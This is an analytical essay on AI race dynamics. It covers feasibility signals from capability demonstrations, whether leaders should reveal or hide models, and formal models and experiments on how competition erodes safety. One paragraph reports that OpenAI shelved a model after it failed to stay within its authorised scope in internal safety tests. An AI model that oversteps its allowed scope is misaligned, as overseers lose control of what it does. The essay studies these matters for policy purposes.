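Feasibility signals arguably matter little now among the leading AI developers, which use similar hardware and broadly similar methods and have seen AI systems master one benchmark after another. If a developer already thinks it has a 90 percent chance of reaching the next capability, the break-even share is at least 0.9, so almost any loss of customers outweighs the encouragement. The developer carries on because the work still pays, and would have carried on without the news.

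These developers can still learn how soon things will happen. KrASIA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman weighs in on DeepSeek* reports that Altman, speaking about DeepSeek in February 2025, said OpenAI had known serious competitors would appear at some point but not exactly when. As in the earlier example of firms that doubted only the speed of an approach, such a success should change a developer's schedule more than its direction.

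This argument is weaker for new methods than for new levels of performance. Before September 2024, a developer could be confident that models would eventually do well on mathematics exams and still doubt that reinforcement learning would get them there. o1 gave such a developer a reason to move people and computing power from other approaches to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero then settled a narrower question by showing that a model doesn't need human-written reasoning to start from. The next demonstration of an unproven method will give rivals the same chance to learn, even if they already expect to succeed somehow.

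Investors know less than developers and can react more strongly. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17 percent of its value, or almost $600 billion. The cost figure that alarmed investors had appeared in the V3 paper a month earlier, and AI researchers had been discussing it since. Investors had presumably learned something about cost rather than that reasoning models were possible, which o1 had already shown. They disagreed about the consequences. Fortune (2025) quoted a Morningstar analyst who said that lower spending by the big technology companies would hurt the whole industry, but that cheaper AI could also lead to wider use and more demand for computing power. Futurism reported soon afterwards that the American industry still planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure.

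Governments may also learn from a demonstration what developers in their country already took for granted. R1 showed officials in Washington that a Chinese company could come close to the American leader despite limits on the chips it could buy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded by calling for tighter export controls. Such controls raise a laggard's costs but cannot undo what it has learned, so they work best against laggards whose return on further work barely exceeds its cost. A government that is behind might instead start funding a national project it had thought hopeless.

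Smaller firms can learn the most from a rival's demonstration, but they are the least certain to have the means to use it. After o1, a firm with a modest budget could accept that the approach worked for OpenAI and still doubt that it would work without OpenAI's resources. R1 reduced that doubt, because DeepSeek had fewer resources and published most of its recipe. DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train several much smaller models, which reasoned better than the models they were built from, and released them. A small firm could build on these without repeating the large training run. But so could every other small firm, and any firm that planned to sell its own reasoning model now had to compete with one that was free to download.

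## Deciding whether to reveal an AI capability

A developer that reaches a new capability first can decide how much to reveal to its rivals. It can stay silent, announce the result, let people use the system, or publish its methods.

| Choice | What rivals learn | What the leader gains | Position of the public and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing, unless the news leaks | The longest lead, and private use of the system | Cannot prepare or object |
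| Announcing a result | That the result is possible | Credit, investors and recruits | Can prepare, but depend on the developer's account |
| Releasing access | How well the system works, with outputs to train on | Revenue and feedback | Can test the system, or misuse it |
| Publishing methods | How to build it | Credit and outside improvements | Can examine and reproduce the work, as can anyone who would misuse it |

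Developers often combine these choices, as OpenAI did with o1.

In an invented example, a leader can stay silent about a capability, announce it, sell access to it, or sell access and publish its methods. The leader counts only what it earns while nobody else has the capability. Rivals take 20 months to match it if the leader stays silent, 12 after an announcement, 10 if they can also use the system, and 4 if they can also read how it works. Using the system inside the company is worth 2 units a month, and selling access adds 5. Silence is then worth 40 units (20 × 2), an announcement alone 24 (12 × 2), access 70 (10 × 7), and access with published methods 28 (4 × 7).

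Announcing the result without opening access ranks last because it shows rivals that the problem can be solved and brings in no revenue. It is better than silence only if it attracts funding, recruits or prestige worth more than 16. A leader may still prefer it if access would be dangerous. Otherwise, once the leader has announced the result, opening access shortens its lead by only two more months.

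Silence becomes more valuable than access if the system is very useful for AI research. If internal use is worth 6 a month, silence is worth 120 and access is worth 110. A leader may therefore have the strongest commercial reason to hide the systems that governments would most want to know about.

### The argument for holding back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general argument in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Data hazards resemble method spillover. He notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb can make others more likely to succeed in building one, and this kind of idea hazard is a feasibility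 signal.

He also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to something already known is dangerous. A rival's engineers might learn nothing new from a demonstration, but it could still persuade the rival's directors or government to fund work the engineers had long proposed.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applies similar reasoning to AI. He thinks that openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good, and that the short-term effects of openness are mostly beneficial. But openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. He is less sure about capabilities than about the other two. In a tighter race, a developer might be unable to win while using any safety method that slows its work or reduces performance. For example, a leader that is 12 months ahead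 can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If a demonstration helps its nearest rival close the gap to three months, the leader would lose its lead by running the same tests.

Anthropic has said that it held back a model partly for this reason. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them, even when it published no methods. It began to release Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

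This is a company's account of its own motives, published as it began selling the model. Still, it shows that a developer took the feasibility signal seriously enough to give it as a reason for delay.

### Whether silence works

While Anthropic waited, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the public learned anyway what such systems could do. One developer's silence delays the news only until another reveals something similar. If four others have the same capability and each would independently reveal it after 12 months on average, the first will do so after about three months. A developer far ahead of everyone else can delay the news for much longer, and its demonstration would also teach rivals the most.

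Rivals may also steal a capability that the leader keeps secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Theft of algorithmic secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was among the most common events. Because the findings are three facilitators' recollections of a game whose rules influence what players try, they don't show how often theft happens in reality. But if a rival does steal the weights, the leader's silence no longer hides the capability from that rival, only from others, including the public.

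The facilitators also concluded that governments and the public will always be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless they regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. Companies in the games tended to emphasise safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. A government that first hears about a capability at release has had no time to prepare defences, and governments may prepare for the wrong thing if they rely on the developer's description.

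Secrecy can also speed up a race, because rivals who know nothing may assume the worst. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the American atomic bomb project. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

An announcement without proof can also make a rival work faster. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up the contest. The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. When they discovered the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

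### Two decisions by OpenAI

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. This is close to a pure feasibility signal. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers can check those proofs without trusting OpenAI or using the model, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

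Rivals can learn from the manuscripts that one model can produce research mathematics on many problems. OpenAI's claim in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, was based on the same model's work, so a rival that believed the claim had already learned the most surprising part. The larger collection adds evidence that the first result was not a lucky exception.

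A finished proof does not show how many other problems the model failed to solve, what each attempt cost or how much people helped. A model that produced 722 manuscripts from 1,000 problems is far more capable than one that needed 100,000 problems to produce the same number. The manuscripts also help rivals little in reproducing the method, because they are few compared with the reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to train R1, and a proof usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it.

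OpenAI gained credit while keeping control of the model, and mathematicians gained results they could check and use. But outsiders could not test whether the same model was equally good at something more dangerous, such as finding flaws in software. A government would need access to the model, or an evaluator with access, to find out.

OpenAI had instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Rivals could learn from this that OpenAI had a newer model close to release, but also that such models might be hard to make safe enough to sell.

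Suppose a rival had thought its own next model had a 60 percent chance of passing a similar test. Because the two companies train their models in similar ways, the rival judges that OpenAI's model was 30 percent likely to fail if the rival's model would pass, and 60 percent likely to fail if the rival's model would not. After learning of OpenAI's failure, the rival should lower its estimate to about 43 percent. As in the drug trials Krieger studied, a failure is more informative when the failed project is similar to one's own.

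The commercial effect is the opposite. A model that OpenAI does not sell takes no customers from rivals, so a rival with a model ready for release has more to gain from releasing it. A leader that holds back for safety may therefore warn its rivals while giving them more commercial reason to release their own models.

As with GPT-5.5, a rival model released within weeks of either decision is probably not a response to it. Better evidence of a response would be a developer moving computing power into formal mathematics, or delaying its own release to repeat the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

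### When rivals learn how close they are

Several formal models and one experiment examine how safety in such races changes when competitors learn about each other's position or behaviour. None of them covers the case where a firm learns from a rival's success that a problem can be solved.

In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability and gives up some of it for safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. The remainder is its performance, k. The first state's chance of winning is

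e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With m at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and the chance of a disaster that harms both states is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but they cut safety to get ahead if they find they are close. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader sets its safety level at the capability gap divided by the states' enmity, which measures how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster. With an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50 percent at a gap of 0.45 and 90 percent at a gap of 0.09.

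Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, across all possible gaps between developers, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. In their numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6. They suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology refines an existing one. In their model, keeping capabilities private is therefore safer if frontier AI fits that description and the leading developers are close together, but revealing capabilities is safer for a new method with uncertain results.

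The states in this model may be unsure of their own capability as well as their rival's. But the two capabilities are independent, so neither state can learn from the other whether the technology works. Adding a feasibility signal would weaken the case for making capabilities public, because a state that learns it is far behind might also learn that the technology is possible and start a project it would otherwise have skipped.

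Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of publicity between close rivals. The United States already had a satellite programme when Sputnik went up in October 1957, but President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. The launch made it one, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The Americans had not doubted that a satellite was feasible, so Sputnik shows that a demonstration can speed up a rival even without giving it new evidence of feasibility.

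Their example of successful secrecy is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race. This is weaker evidence, because the two superpowers already had nuclear weapons and South Africa's neighbours may have been unable to build them regardless of what they knew.

### Falling behind in an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see their position in a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, for example 2.4 instead of 1 when the other player chose Safe.

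The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of ending it. The player who was ahead won 100 units. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The risk grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

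Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and their results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same analysis suggests instead that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

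The opponent's last move was a better predictor. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This suggests that a leader who visibly takes risks may do more to encourage others to take them than one who is only seen to be ahead. But choices in one round depend on everything that came before, so the pattern does not prove that one player's move caused the next.

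All participants knew that development would succeed and could always see how far the other player had got. So the experiment didn't test the effect of a feasibility signal or of hiding a lead. A follow-up could hide the players' positions from each other in half the pairs until the end, then compare how often trailing players chose Unsafe in the two groups.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

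A developer that wants to slow down also has to consider how soon its rivals will notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced firm and lasts until both have stopped. Both firms know that the technology can advance, so neither has anything to learn about feasibility.

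If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival stood still. If firms learn this slowly, the first to stop loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and still faces the danger that rival creates. Racing until disaster can then be an equilibrium, meaning that each firm's choice is its best response to the other's. In one numerical example, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

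Detecting a rival's stop sooner does not always help firms stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever be willing to stop. With the same figures, the firms can still agree to stop together if a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to notice. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, the agreement fails because each firm loses little by racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Below 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will soon follow.

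By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would not by itself reassure a rival. The public can see that a model has not been released, but not whether the developer is still improving it.

### Hidden models and agreed limits

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine the gap between internal and released models. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means both firms advance no faster than safety research does.

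To put figures on this, suppose that development at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 50 percent. Safety research moves at half of full speed. If the risk of disaster is constant once firms outrun safety, their formulas give two cutoffs:

- Below 5 percent a year, pacing cannot last, because the extra growth from racing is worth the danger.
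- Between 5 and 30 percent, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 30 percent, a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that always races, so perpetual racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

This supports the argument that a visible danger can encourage restraint. If a demonstration convinced firms that the risk was 10 percent a year rather than 3, pacing would become possible. But the same demonstration might also convince them that their own progress raised profits at 70 percent a year rather than 60. The lower cutoff would then double to 10 percent, and most of the new room for restraint would disappear. In the model itself, firms know the risk and the profits from the start.

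Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capability stays hidden until it releases the model. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. With the figures above and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, firms can keep to the agreement only if the delay before release is no longer than a year at a 10 percent risk, or about five months at a 7 percent risk.

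A developer that postpones a release for safety lengthens this delay. In the model, a hidden system harms nobody, so postponing release at least postpones the danger. In practice, a system that can act on the internet may cause harm while its developer is still testing it. A developer that withholds a system might therefore also need to show rivals what it has.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before release, for instance by having evaluators from an organisation such as METR work inside the company. In their model, this doesn't encourage rivals by showing that progress is possible, because firms already know that it is. Where rivals still have doubts, a report that describes a new result could encourage them. An evaluator could instead tell the other parties to an agreement how much computing power a developer is using and whether it has kept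 to the agreed pace. The evaluator could separately brief a government on a dangerous capability, although an official who hears of it might want a national project to match it.

### Publishing everything, or only part

Bostrom worried that publishing methods would make the race closer, but Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that complete openness would slow it. In Gan's model, capability advances predictably with computing power, so here too nobody learns about feasibility. Three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 percent. These figures depend on an illustrative scenario and are not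 forecasts.

If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speeding up would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would have to consider all the danger its research added instead of only its own share. Together, these changes would slow the labs to the pace of the common rule.

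The disagreement with Bostrom is partly about how complete the openness is. If labs publish late or keep their best work private, followers get closer but the leader still has a prize to defend. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states cut safety most in this situation. Gan acknowledges that real releases lag, that labs keep some research private and that published findings also reach foreign rivals. If only one lab published everything, it would therefore give away its methods without ending the race.

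A leader could instead share its methods conditionally. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it. When being ahead is very valuable, however, it holds only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. The leader must also have kept some discoveries unpublished so that it has something to trade.
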